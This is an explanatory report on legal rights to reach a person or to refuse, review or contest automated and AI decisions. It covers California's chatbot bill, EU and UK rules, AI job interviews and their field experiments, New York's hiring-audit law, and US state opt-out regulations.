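The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that companies use chatbots largely because demand for customer service rises and falls, and that the five-minute version of the bill would make them hire more agents instead. It also pointed out that the bill did not require businesses to record their response times, so prosecutors would have to build cases from customers' complaints alone.

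Business groups made similar arguments in a June letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), whose signatories included the California Bankers Association and the state's credit unions. They warned that strict time limits would force companies to staff for peak demand at all times and raise prices. They also said that agents under pressure would make more mistakes, some of which could compromise customers' data, and that companies would find it harder to prioritize fraud cases over routine questions. The groups argued that the phone is not inherently better than digital channels, since checking a customer's identity often requires documents. The letter does not estimate the cost.

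A union, the Communications Workers of America's District 9, sponsored the bill, partly to protect customer service jobs. It argued that chatbots struggle with complex problems and that people who can't reach the help they need may put their health, work or basic needs at risk. The bill's author, Assembly member Zbur, said automated systems repeat scripted answers or disconnect calls without solving anything. In reply to the complaints about cost, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the good-faith amendment had significantly reduced the burden on businesses.

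The appointment option has since removed much of the objection about peaks in demand, because a bank can now take the fraud case first and book the routine question for the next day. The law limits how long customers wait but not how long an agent may talk to them, so there is less reason to worry about rushed agents. Managers could still press agents to hurry to shorten the queue.

The objection about enforcement has grown stronger because the final law still does not require businesses to record waiting times, and legislators dropped an earlier requirement for a process to handle complaints from customers who couldn't reach anyone. The Reason Foundation would rather judge companies on whether they solve customers' problems, by person or machine. That standard would reward companies with good chatbots, but somebody would have to decide what counts as solved. If businesses could treat a customer's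 silence as success, the standard would have the same flaw as containment. It also would not give customers a right to reach a person, which the bill's supporters wanted.

By September the business groups had won several of the changes they asked for in June. The final law defines Californians by account address, excuses failures caused by outages, and exempts lines reserved for other businesses. The groups did not get lower fines, a 48-hour window for callbacks, or the removal of prospective customers from the law.

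They also failed to win an amendment that would have limited the duties to cases where the chatbot could not deal with the customer's concern. The final law lets a customer ask for a person in the first message. With the amendment, a bank could have made every customer try the chatbot first, and customers would have had a right to a person only if it failed.

### The EU's rule for financial services

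According to Matheson's *Ireland's new distance financial services rules*, Ireland signed regulations on 30 June 2026 to put into national law an EU directive on financial services that people buy at a distance, such as online or by phone. EU countries were supposed to do this by 19 December 2025 and apply the rules from 19 June 2026. In July the Irish broadcaster Newstalk reported that shoppers would soon have the right to ask for a person instead of a chatbot (Wilson (2026), in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*), but the change was much narrower because the directive covers only financial services bought at a distance.

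Under the Council of the EU's final text of Directive 2023/2673, consumers dealing with a company that uses online tools have the right "to request and to obtain human intervention" before signing a contract, in the same language as the information about the contract. After signing, they have this right only "in justified cases". An explanatory paragraph, reproduced by Eurlexa, includes chatbots and automated investment advice among these online tools. It says human help before signing should be free and available during business hours. After signing, help could cover renewing a contract, major difficulties for the consumer, or a need for more explanation of the terms, so long as this does not put an undue burden on the company.

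The EU directive's right to reach a person is of limited use to existing bank customers because of when it applies. Under the directive, opening an account is the contract, while later deposits and withdrawals are operations within it. A customer who wants to ask a person about a missing payment must therefore have a "justified" case, and the meaning of that word is open to argument. The directive has no company size threshold, but it also sets no deadline for the person to respond. California's law sets a time limit and covers everyday problems with an existing account, but applies only to very large companies.

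In Ireland, consumer and financial regulators can prosecute companies that break the rules on distance contracts for financial services, according to A&L Goodbody's *European Union (Distance Contracts for Financial Services) Regulations 2026 signed into law*. The finance minister, Simon Harris, said people buying financial products online should have the same protections as those buying in person (Law Society of Ireland, *Stronger financial-product purchase protection in law*, 2026).

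A separate EU law on consumer credit also gives consumers a right to human help, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*. LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) noted that, outside such sector-specific laws, EU consumers had no general right to reach a person when dealing with a company's chatbot. The directive now lets someone opening a savings account online in Dublin insist on speaking to a person first, but it doesn't cover a shopper using a chatbot to complain about a lost parcel.

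## Hiring: refusing an AI screen when the employer decides

If a job applicant refuses an AI screen, the employer can pass them over without giving a reason, whereas a bank customer who insists on speaking to a person is still a customer. Refusing may therefore be riskier in hiring than in the other essential services, even where the employer allows it. Yet when a recruitment firm in the Philippines let thousands of applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer, 78 percent of those who made a choice picked the AI.

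### What an applicant can see and refuse

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of US organisations using AI for personnel work rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 43 percent in 2025. Hiring is the most common use.

Software often screens job applications before anyone reads them. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. More than 90 percent of those with recruitment software used it to filter or rank applicants, and 88 percent agreed that qualified people get screened out because their résumés don't match the job description exactly. An applicant who sees only an online form and perhaps a later rejection has no chance to refuse the screening.

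Online tests are easier to notice, but the applicant may not know how software uses the score, and skipping a compulsory test ends the application. Recorded interviews are even easier to notice. The applicant answers on-screen questions on a website, and a person or, increasingly, an AI system later assesses the video. Banks, retailers and parts of Canada's federal public service use these interviews, according to The Tyee (2025). HireVue, a large US supplier, has completed more than 70 million of them, according to The Walrus' *Companies Are Outsourcing Job Interviews to AI. What Could Go Wrong?* Applicants know they are being recorded but can't necessarily tell whether a person or an AI system will assess the video.

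In a live AI interview, the software also asks the questions. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes questions from the job description, asks follow-ups during a 30- to 40-minute conversation, and gives the recruiter a rating for each skill and an overall score out of 100. The recruiter can also watch the video but typically doesn't. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that a smooth conversation can still produce a poor assessment, because an AI interviewer can ask irrelevant questions or reward a way of speaking unrelated to the job.

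An applicant can refuse a recorded or live AI interview by not doing it, but unless the employer offers a human alternative, that amounts to withdrawing from the hiring process.

### A choice between a recruiter and an AI

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for large US and European companies. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, paying about $280 to $435 a month. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and 67,056 were eligible. Of these, 40,103 were randomly assigned to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

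The AI interviewed applicants by phone, using the same interview guide as the recruiters. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the hiring decision. Whether the interviewer was an AI or a person, applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test before deciding whether to offer a job.

| Share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
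|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

All three differences are too large to put down to chance. Offers rose by about one percentage point, a relative increase of 12 percent. Only 15 percent of the firm's recruiters had predicted a rise. The AI covered 6.8 topics on average, against 5.5 for human interviewers, and recruiters scored its interviews higher than their own. They knew which interviews the AI had conducted, so some of them may have been lenient. If so, it did no visible harm to the firm. Of the people who accepted an offer after an AI interview, 60 percent were still in the job a month after starting, compared with 57 percent after a human interview. In the revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the hired workers' productivity.

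Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally in a follow-up survey, although they found the AI less natural. About 3 percent of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6 percent of those interviewed by a recruiter. Only 14 percent of those invited completed the survey, so these answers are weaker evidence than the hiring records.

The 78 percent who chose the AI had a real job at stake, which is rare in research on refusing AI. Convenience probably mattered, because the AI could interview them at any hour, including straight after the invitation. Of the survey respondents who thought AI would affect them badly at work, 65 percent still chose it.

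The offer was not quite neutral, because applicants who didn't choose in time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. This may have tipped some of them towards it. But applicants who came to a recruitment site in person were asked by a human recruiter, and 69 percent of them still chose the AI, compared with 82 percent of those who applied remotely. Most of these applicants evidently did not mind an AI interviewer, and many preferred one.

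In the group given a choice, 22 percent of applicants picked a recruiter. Where the firm assigned the AI, only 5 percent of interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to keep talking to it. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 5 percent leaves out people who never took the call. Still, they suggest that many applicants who would have picked a person went ahead with the AI when they weren't offered one.

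Job seekers also care whether a person makes the decision. Wang and colleagues showed 1,919 US job seekers pairs of invented hiring systems with randomly varied features and asked which they would rather face. A system in which AI made suggestions and a human decided was 29 percentage points more likely to be picked than one in which AI decided alone. The right to ask for a human evaluation from the start, which is an opt-out, added 13 points, and a human review after rejection added 16. Cutting the share of qualified people wrongly rejected from 30 to 10 percent added 29 points.

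Job seekers valued the opt-out about as much when the system rarely made mistakes as when it often did, so they may value it partly for reasons other than avoiding errors, such as being treated with respect. Their choices were hypothetical, and every feature was free. For the applicants in the Philippines, a human already made the decision, which was the feature US job seekers valued most. If the AI had also made the decision, far fewer than 78 percent might have chosen it.

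The paper discloses that Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post as PSG's Chief AI Economist after the experiment ended. It also states that the firm supplied the data but played no part in the analysis.

### Applicants who withdraw

Other employers have seen large numbers of applicants drop out. Aka and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the company that makes the interviewing software, studied 34,493 applications for a junior engineering job. One group had to complete an AI interview before a recruiter looked at their applications, and about 75 percent of them did not complete it.

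The experiment cannot show how much of the 75 percent dropout came from dislike of AI and how much from reluctance to spend half an hour on one application among many, because the other group faced no interview at that stage. Five months later, 16 percent of those who had dropped out reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21 percent of those who had completed the AI interview and failed it. Aka and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the dropouts were looking for work less actively, but say aversion to AI could have played a part. Employers have a reason to accept these losses, since in a related experiment, candidates whom recruiters shortlisted with the help of the AI's report passed the final human interview 46 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for those shortlisted without it.

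In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three real technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and assigned 3,296 applicants to a recorded interview, a live online interview with a person, or no interview. The recorded interview cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points and the live one by 17, though the second figure is rough because the live group had only 94 people. Highly qualified applicants withdrew from recorded interviews too, and women were 5 points less likely than men to complete one.

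Human assessors were to review about half of the recorded interviews, so the drop reflects a dislike of talking to a screen as much as a dislike of AI. In a separate hypothetical experiment, participants expected recorded interviews to be less fair and to involve more competition. Some of the women who withdrew may have misjudged their chances, because the AI tool scored women higher than professional recruiters did, and the share of women on its shortlists was over 10 percentage points higher.

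Telling jobseekers that AI is involved in hiring can drive some away. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, participation was about a quarter lower when people were told that AI did the matching than when they were told a human did it or were told nothing. Jackson reports in *Job Applicants Are Facing AI Interviewers* that an employer at the investment startup FinChat acknowledged that some applicants drop out when they learn an AI will interview them.

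Much of the contrast with the Philippines may come from what the AI replaces. There, applicants compared an AI interview with a human one and could often have the AI interview sooner. In Aka's experiment, the AI interview was an extra task before any person had shown interest. Applicants who stay in the process have not necessarily accepted the system. In a study by Wang and colleagues, job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of five, but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24.

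### When the employer can see who refused

Suppose an employer does offer a human interview to anyone who refuses the AI. Its recruiters have time for only a few interviews, so it must decide which applicants look promising enough. The AI accurately scores those who accept it. The employer knows only that the others refused, so it assumes each of them would have scored the average for all refusers.

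Five hypothetical applicants would score 90 (Ana), 80 (Ben), 70 (Chloe), 60 (Dev) and 50 (Ella) on an AI screen. All five dislike the AI, and each would give up 4 points to avoid it. At first they all refuse, and the employer assumes that each would score the average, 70. Ana would do better by accepting the AI, because her score of 90 minus 4 points for her dislike is 86. Ben would also do better by accepting, with 76 against 70. Chloe would get only 66, so she keeps refusing.

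| Who is refusing | Score the employer assumes | Who now gives in |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70 | Ana and Ben |
| Chloe, Dev, Ella | 60 | Chloe (66 is better than 60) |
| Dev, Ella | 55 | Dev (56 is better than 55) |
| Ella | 50 | Nobody |

Once Ana and Ben have agreed to the AI screen, refusing looks worse, although nobody's ability has changed. Chloe then gives in, followed by Dev. Only one of the five (20 percent) still opts out, even though all five objected. The employer began by assuming that refusers were average and never set out to punish anyone.

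Economists call this unravelling, and it can stop partway. If each applicant would give up 12 points to avoid the AI, Ana and Ben would still accept it, but the other three would keep refusing. If the figure were above 20, nobody would accept it. This kind of opt-out therefore protects people with strong objections better than people with mild ones. The example assumes that applicants know how they would score and how the employer thinks, but in practice they can only guess.

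Employers do draw conclusions from choices like refusing an AI screen. *When “Signals” Boomerang* found that employers on a freelance platform penalised workers who offered a guarantee, and that those workers did perform worse on average. Offering a guarantee differs from refusing a screen, but employers can see and interpret both choices.

In the Philippines, however, applicants who asked for a human scored higher on average than those who chose the AI, with 3.37 against 3.14 out of 6 on the language test and 49.8 against 47.5 out of 100 on the analytical test. An employer that noticed this could treat refusing the AI as a good sign and accepting it as a bad one, which would put the pressure on people who preferred the AI. Where refusing means dropping out, as in Aka's experiment, an employer might instead conclude that the applicant was not serious about the job.

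Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi used the same experiment to model what happens when employers act on the choice. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, workers gain from having a choice if the employer ignores what it reveals. If the employer uses that information without applicants knowing, high-ability applicants gain and low-ability ones lose. When everyone understands that the choice counts, low-ability applicants are still worse off than under random assignment.

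Hiding an applicant's choice of interviewer from recruiters would help, but it is hard to do. PSG's recruiters could see whether the AI had interviewed a remote applicant, but they could not tell whether the applicant had chosen it, only because the firm was assigning other applicants at random. If every applicant had a choice, the type of interview would reveal it. An employer could have one team handle refusals and interviews and another judge written answers without knowing who had asked the questions. Chicago Booth suggests limiting how employers use information about the choice, or assigning interviewers at random, which would remove both the signal and the opt-out.

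### New York City's notice law

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for jobs. Employers may use it only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool picked 40 percent of women and 50 percent of men, the ratio for women would be 0.8.

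Employers must also notify candidates ten business days in advance, as *Pramana* (2026) notes. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the city's rules don't require employers to provide one, according to Wang and colleagues. The penalty starts at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that researchers found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. This count doesn't show how many employers broke the law, because nobody knows how many of the city's many employers should have published an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and those that conclude it doesn't don't have to disclose anything.

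In December 2025, New York State's auditors published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. They called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

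The department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. As a result, applicants often don't know that AI is screening them, according to the state comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints are unlikely to reveal these violations, since people rarely complain about software they don't know is being used. An employer that obeys the law may also lose applicants to one that doesn't disclose its use of AI, if the effect of disclosure on jobseekers carries over to New York. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

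### Mobley v. Workday

Applicants who could not refuse a screen can still sue over its results. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a California company whose hiring software many employers use. Mobley alleges that the software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him, as Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*. An audit under New York's law would test only for the alleged racial bias, because it covers race and sex but not age or disability.

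In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The surviving claims include disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every other state and country instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

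The ruling lets the claims go forward but does not decide whether the software discriminated. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier federal claim about software that rejected applicants because of their age was settled in 2023. Mobley's case has already lasted three years, probably far longer than any of the vacancies stayed open.

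## Legal rights to refuse or contest an automated decision

Derek Mobley had to sue after the rejections because he had no earlier chance to object to the software. Laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and some US states give people rights they can use before or soon after a decision. Four of these are easily confused: the right to be told about an automated decision, the right to refuse it in advance (the only one that is an opt-out), the right to have a person review the outcome, and the right to contest it.

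If a loan applicant has only the right to be told, the bank must disclose that software will decide, and perhaps explain how, but can use it even if the applicant objects. New York City's Local Law 144 gives job applicants little more than this. A right to refuse lets the applicant have a loan officer decide from the start. Under a right to review, the software decides first, and an employee looks again if the applicant asks. A right to contest lets the applicant argue back, for instance by showing that the software counted a debt they had already paid. Without that right, an employee could review the whole file, never learn about the payment, and repeat the mistake.

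A right to reach a person, as in AB 1609 and the EU rule on financial services sold at a distance, differs from a right to refuse or contest an automated decision, because the person who answers may have no power over that decision.

### Article 22: a ban or an opt-out?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, gives people a right "not to be subject to" a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. An AI scribe or an automated phone menu rarely makes a decision of that kind, so Article 22 does little to help people who want to refuse those tools.

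The rule has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

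Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions or only gives people a right to object to them. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans from a bank that uses software to decide and meets none of the article's exceptions, and 50 of them object. Under a right to object, a person must decide those 50 cases, and the software can decide the other 950. Under a prohibition, a person must decide all 1,000, including the cases of applicants who never noticed the software.

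The wording of Article 22 suggests a right to object, since it uses the word "right" and the article sits among other rights that people have to invoke, such as access to their data. But the exceptions suggest a prohibition, because organisations would hardly need an exception for people who explicitly consent if software could already decide about anyone who stayed silent. European data protection authorities read the article as a prohibition in their guidelines, and AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, calls it a general ban.

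The EU's Court of Justice agreed with data protection authorities in a December 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, which applies without people having to invoke it individually.

Because of its exceptions, Article 22 seldom works as an opt-out. A bank that relies on consent must ask customers first, which makes the system opt-in. A bank that relies on the contract exception can run the software on everyone, and its customers cannot refuse; they can only seek a review or contest the result afterwards.

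The contract exception can also cover job applicants. The data protection authorities' guidelines give the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications, which might need automated shortlisting before it could sign a contract with anyone. But the authorities also wrote that automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work just as well, so an employer with 80 applications would have trouble relying on the exception.

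Article 21 of the GDPR gives people the right to object to the use of their data, which is the regulation's nearest equivalent to a general opt-out. The right applies when an organisation relies on its own legitimate interests or on a public task, but not when it relies on consent or a contract. The organisation can override the objection if it has compelling reasons, except in direct marketing.

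### When a person is involved

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can avoid it by having a person make the decision. The European authorities' guidelines require that person to have the authority and competence to change the result, and to consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely approves whatever the software proposes, the decision still counts as solely automated.

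Genuine human review is hard to guarantee. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, notes that employees may "rubber stamp" a computer's advice because they lack the time, context or skills to judge it, or because they want to reduce their own responsibility. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, cite many studies in which people relied too heavily on a model's recommendations, even when these were wrong. Explanations, which an organisation might add to help its reviewers, made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was correct.

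A reviewer's formal power to override an automated decision may have little effect in practice. In one US case, a hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's, and she was refused pain relief. She found out why, but her doctors were afraid to override the system. In Europe, a hospital in the same position could argue that the doctors had made the decision, so Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply.

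Courts can examine whether a claimed human review was meaningful. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had been involved in the decisions. The court found that for most of the drivers this involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because no employee had spoken to them, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied.

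The SCHUFA case concerned a different way of avoiding the rule. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that it merely produced the score and that the bank made the decision. If the court had accepted this argument, she would have been entitled to an explanation only from the bank, which couldn't have given one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

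The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore still applies when a bank employee makes the final decision but rejects nearly everyone with a low score. It might not apply when a bank treats the score as one factor among several, and the court did not say how much weight the score must carry for the article to apply.

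In February 2025 the court clarified what organisations must tell people about automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, a business data company. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

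This ruling strengthens the right to be told the reasons for a decision, and makes the right to contest it more useful. An applicant who learns that one missed payment made the difference can check whether they missed it. It doesn't help people who would rather have avoided the software altogether.

The Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to flag some requests for benefit advances. An employee decides each flagged request without seeing the model's score, which probably counts as real human involvement. But a right over the final decision doesn't let a claimant avoid the extra day's wait, unless the delay itself counts as a significant decision.

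### The Commission's proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's privacy and data laws. It would have reworded Article 22 so that organisations "may" base a significant decision solely on automated processing if one of the three exceptions applies. It also specified that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could make the same decision.

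The first change kept the same list of exceptions, but EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, argued that it would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. How much this matters depends on how courts treat doubtful cases, because they usually interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. EDRi's objection to the contract change is stronger. If an employer or lender no longer had to show that a person couldn't make the decision, it could use the contract exception for almost any automated decision about an applicant, and Article 22 would give most applicants only a review after the decision.

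Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, backed away from the first change but kept much of the second. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the Commission's restructuring of Article 22. The next draft preserved "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions", according to an April note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The Council of the EU's May draft (2026) restored the wording of a right not to be subject to automated decisions.

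But the April note also describes a recital (an explanatory paragraph) on the contract exception. Under it, an organisation would not have to show that only software could make the decision. Recitals guide judges but do not bind them as articles do, so the Court of Justice could still interpret "necessary" strictly. Even so, a bank with ten loan officers and 200 applications a day would have a better argument than it has now for automating every decision.

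The Council of the EU's June Presidency note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), listed no further changes to either passage. EU ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Two accounts of that position, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) and *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White), focus on cookies, the definition of personal data and AI training, so the June text is the best guide to what the Council wants for Article 22. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, but Parliament has not yet adopted a position, and negotiations cannot begin until it does. Until the Council and Parliament agree, the 2018 text of Article 22 and the court's rulings remain the law.

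### The UK changes the starting point

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most of their significant decisions solely by automated means without meeting one of the old exceptions. They still need a lawful reason to use the data, but they have more reasons to choose from, including their own legitimate interests.

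In return, they must give people information about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Article 22 already required similar safeguards under its contract and consent exceptions, and the Act extends them to the newly permitted decisions.

The old restrictions still apply to sensitive data. For example, an organisation that lets software alone make a significant decision using health data generally needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. Healthcare therefore stays closer to the European rule than banking does. Lenders and recruiters have gained the most freedom, provided their systems don't use sensitive data.

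The change may make little difference to many British borrowers, since lenders could already rely on the contract exception. It matters more where an organisation had neither a contract in prospect nor consent, and so previously had to involve a person in every decision. Software can now make those decisions, and a person reviews them only for people who ask.

The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so a later government could change the definition without a new Act. If a quick glance from an employee counted, more decisions would fall outside the safeguards, and the people affected would lose their right to a proper review.

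Human review can disadvantage the people it is meant to protect. Sargeant and colleagues consider a hypothetical lender that withholds a model's prediction whenever the model is uncertain and leaves a loan officer to decide unaided. Models tend to be less certain about groups with thin or patchy credit records, often because lenders discriminated against them in the past. Of two equally creditworthy people, one could then get a quick automated answer while the other waits longer for a decision that depends on which officer they get. The officer also cannot predict repayment any better than the model can. Sargeant and colleagues think it is legally safer in the UK to show the officer every prediction, with a warning on uncertain ones, but they say it is unclear whether this improves decisions.

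Their lender sends people to a loan officer without asking them. Someone who chooses a slower human decision has at least considered the delay, and may want to be heard as well as assessed correctly, as the US job seekers surveyed by Wang and colleagues seemed to. But the argument is a reason not to assume that a person always makes a better decision.

### An American idea of refusing without penalty

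In October 2022 the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that never had legal force and is now available only in an archive of the Biden administration's website. It is still worth reading because it separates the right to refuse from the right to a review more clearly than most laws do, and it addresses what happens to people who refuse.

Under the Blueprint, people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate", and should "not be disadvantaged for that choice". The White House asked for brief, clear notices, tested on users to make sure people could find and follow them. It also said that neither asking for a person nor using the service that person provides should be unreasonably burdensome. A clinic that accepted a refusal in seconds but put the patient on a three-month waiting list would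 meet the standard for the request but not for the service.

Everyone should be able to turn to a person if an automated system fails, makes an error or produces a result they want to appeal. The White House addressed a practical detail that most laws leave open. If a reviewer overrules the software, the organisation must enter the new decision throughout the system and undo the consequences of the old one. Otherwise a claimant could win a review and have the same software stop the next payment.

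The Blueprint's examples included an unemployment benefits system in Colorado that required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone. No human alternative was readily available, and many people could not get their benefits. A right to contest would have helped them little, because they had never received a decision.

The phrase "where appropriate" was the weak point. The White House said appropriateness should be judged by reasonable expectations in each context, broad access and protection from especially harmful effects. An employer could have argued that applicants no longer expect a person to read their résumés, and that argument would have become more convincing as more employers automated.

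### California's opt-out and its exceptions

The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026. Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions must comply with the requirements for its use by 1 January 2027. Significant decisions are those about financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

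The regulations apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover a business if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Covered businesses must notify people before using the technology, explain how to opt out and give them at least two ways to do it. If someone opts out before processing begins, the business may not process their data with the technology. If they opt out later, it has up to 15 business days to stop. The business may not retaliate against anyone who opts out.

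This is a real opt-out, but a business can choose to let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision instead, which will usually cost it less. Suppose 10,000 people apply to rent homes from a large landlord, whose software accepts 6,000 and rejects 4,000. Employees would have to decide 1,000 cases if 10 percent of all applicants opted out, but only 400 if 10 percent of the rejected applicants appealed. The other 600 people who would have opted out would be accepted by the software they wanted to avoid, and would have no reason to appeal.

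A second exception covers hiring and admissions, if the business uses the technology only to assess a person's ability to do the job or course and the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers allocating work and setting pay. Most employers that screen applicants with software would presumably say they use it to assess ability.

The underlying privacy law narrows the opt-out further. It applies to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so it leaves out public agencies and most non-profit hospitals. It also exempts much of the data that federal privacy laws already cover, including most bank customers' financial information and most medical records. Of the four essential services, hiring has the data that the law covers most fully, but hiring decisions can fall under the exception for assessing ability. The right may be most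 useful to tenants and students.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado has given people a narrower right to refuse since July 2023. The Colorado Privacy Act lets them opt out of profiling, the automated analysis of their data to assess or predict things about them, when it is used in decisions about matters such as lending, housing, healthcare and jobs. Under the state's rules, a company must accept an opt-out if the software decides alone or an employee merely looks over its output, but may refuse if an employee meaningfully considers the data and has the authority to change the result. The Act does not protect people acting as job applicants, and it exempts banks and most health records.

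In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in important decisions. It would have required companies to tell people about the AI, explain adverse decisions, and let people correct their data and appeal to a human reviewer where feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then in May replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027.

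Colorado's new law drops much of what the old one required of companies, such as programmes to manage the risk of discrimination, and keeps mostly the rights to information and review. Companies must tell people when they use covered technology in an important decision, and explain its role if the decision goes against them. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for human review, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. Neither law included a right to refuse an automated decision in advance.

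### Who gets which right

| Law | To be told | To refuse in advance | To have a person review | To contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Yes | Only where the organisation needs consent; otherwise a ban or no choice | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | Yes, under the same exceptions |
| UK, from February 2026 | Yes | No general right; consent is one route for sensitive data | Yes | Yes |
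| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Yes, before use | Yes, unless the business offers an appeal or a work or admissions exception applies | Only if the business offers it in place of the opt-out | Through the same appeal |
| Colorado Privacy Act | Yes | Yes, if no employee meaningfully considers the decision; not for job applicants or bank customers | No | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Yes | No | Yes, where commercially reasonable | By correcting data and asking for review |
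| Blueprint, 2022 (never binding) | Yes | Yes, where appropriate | Yes | Yes |

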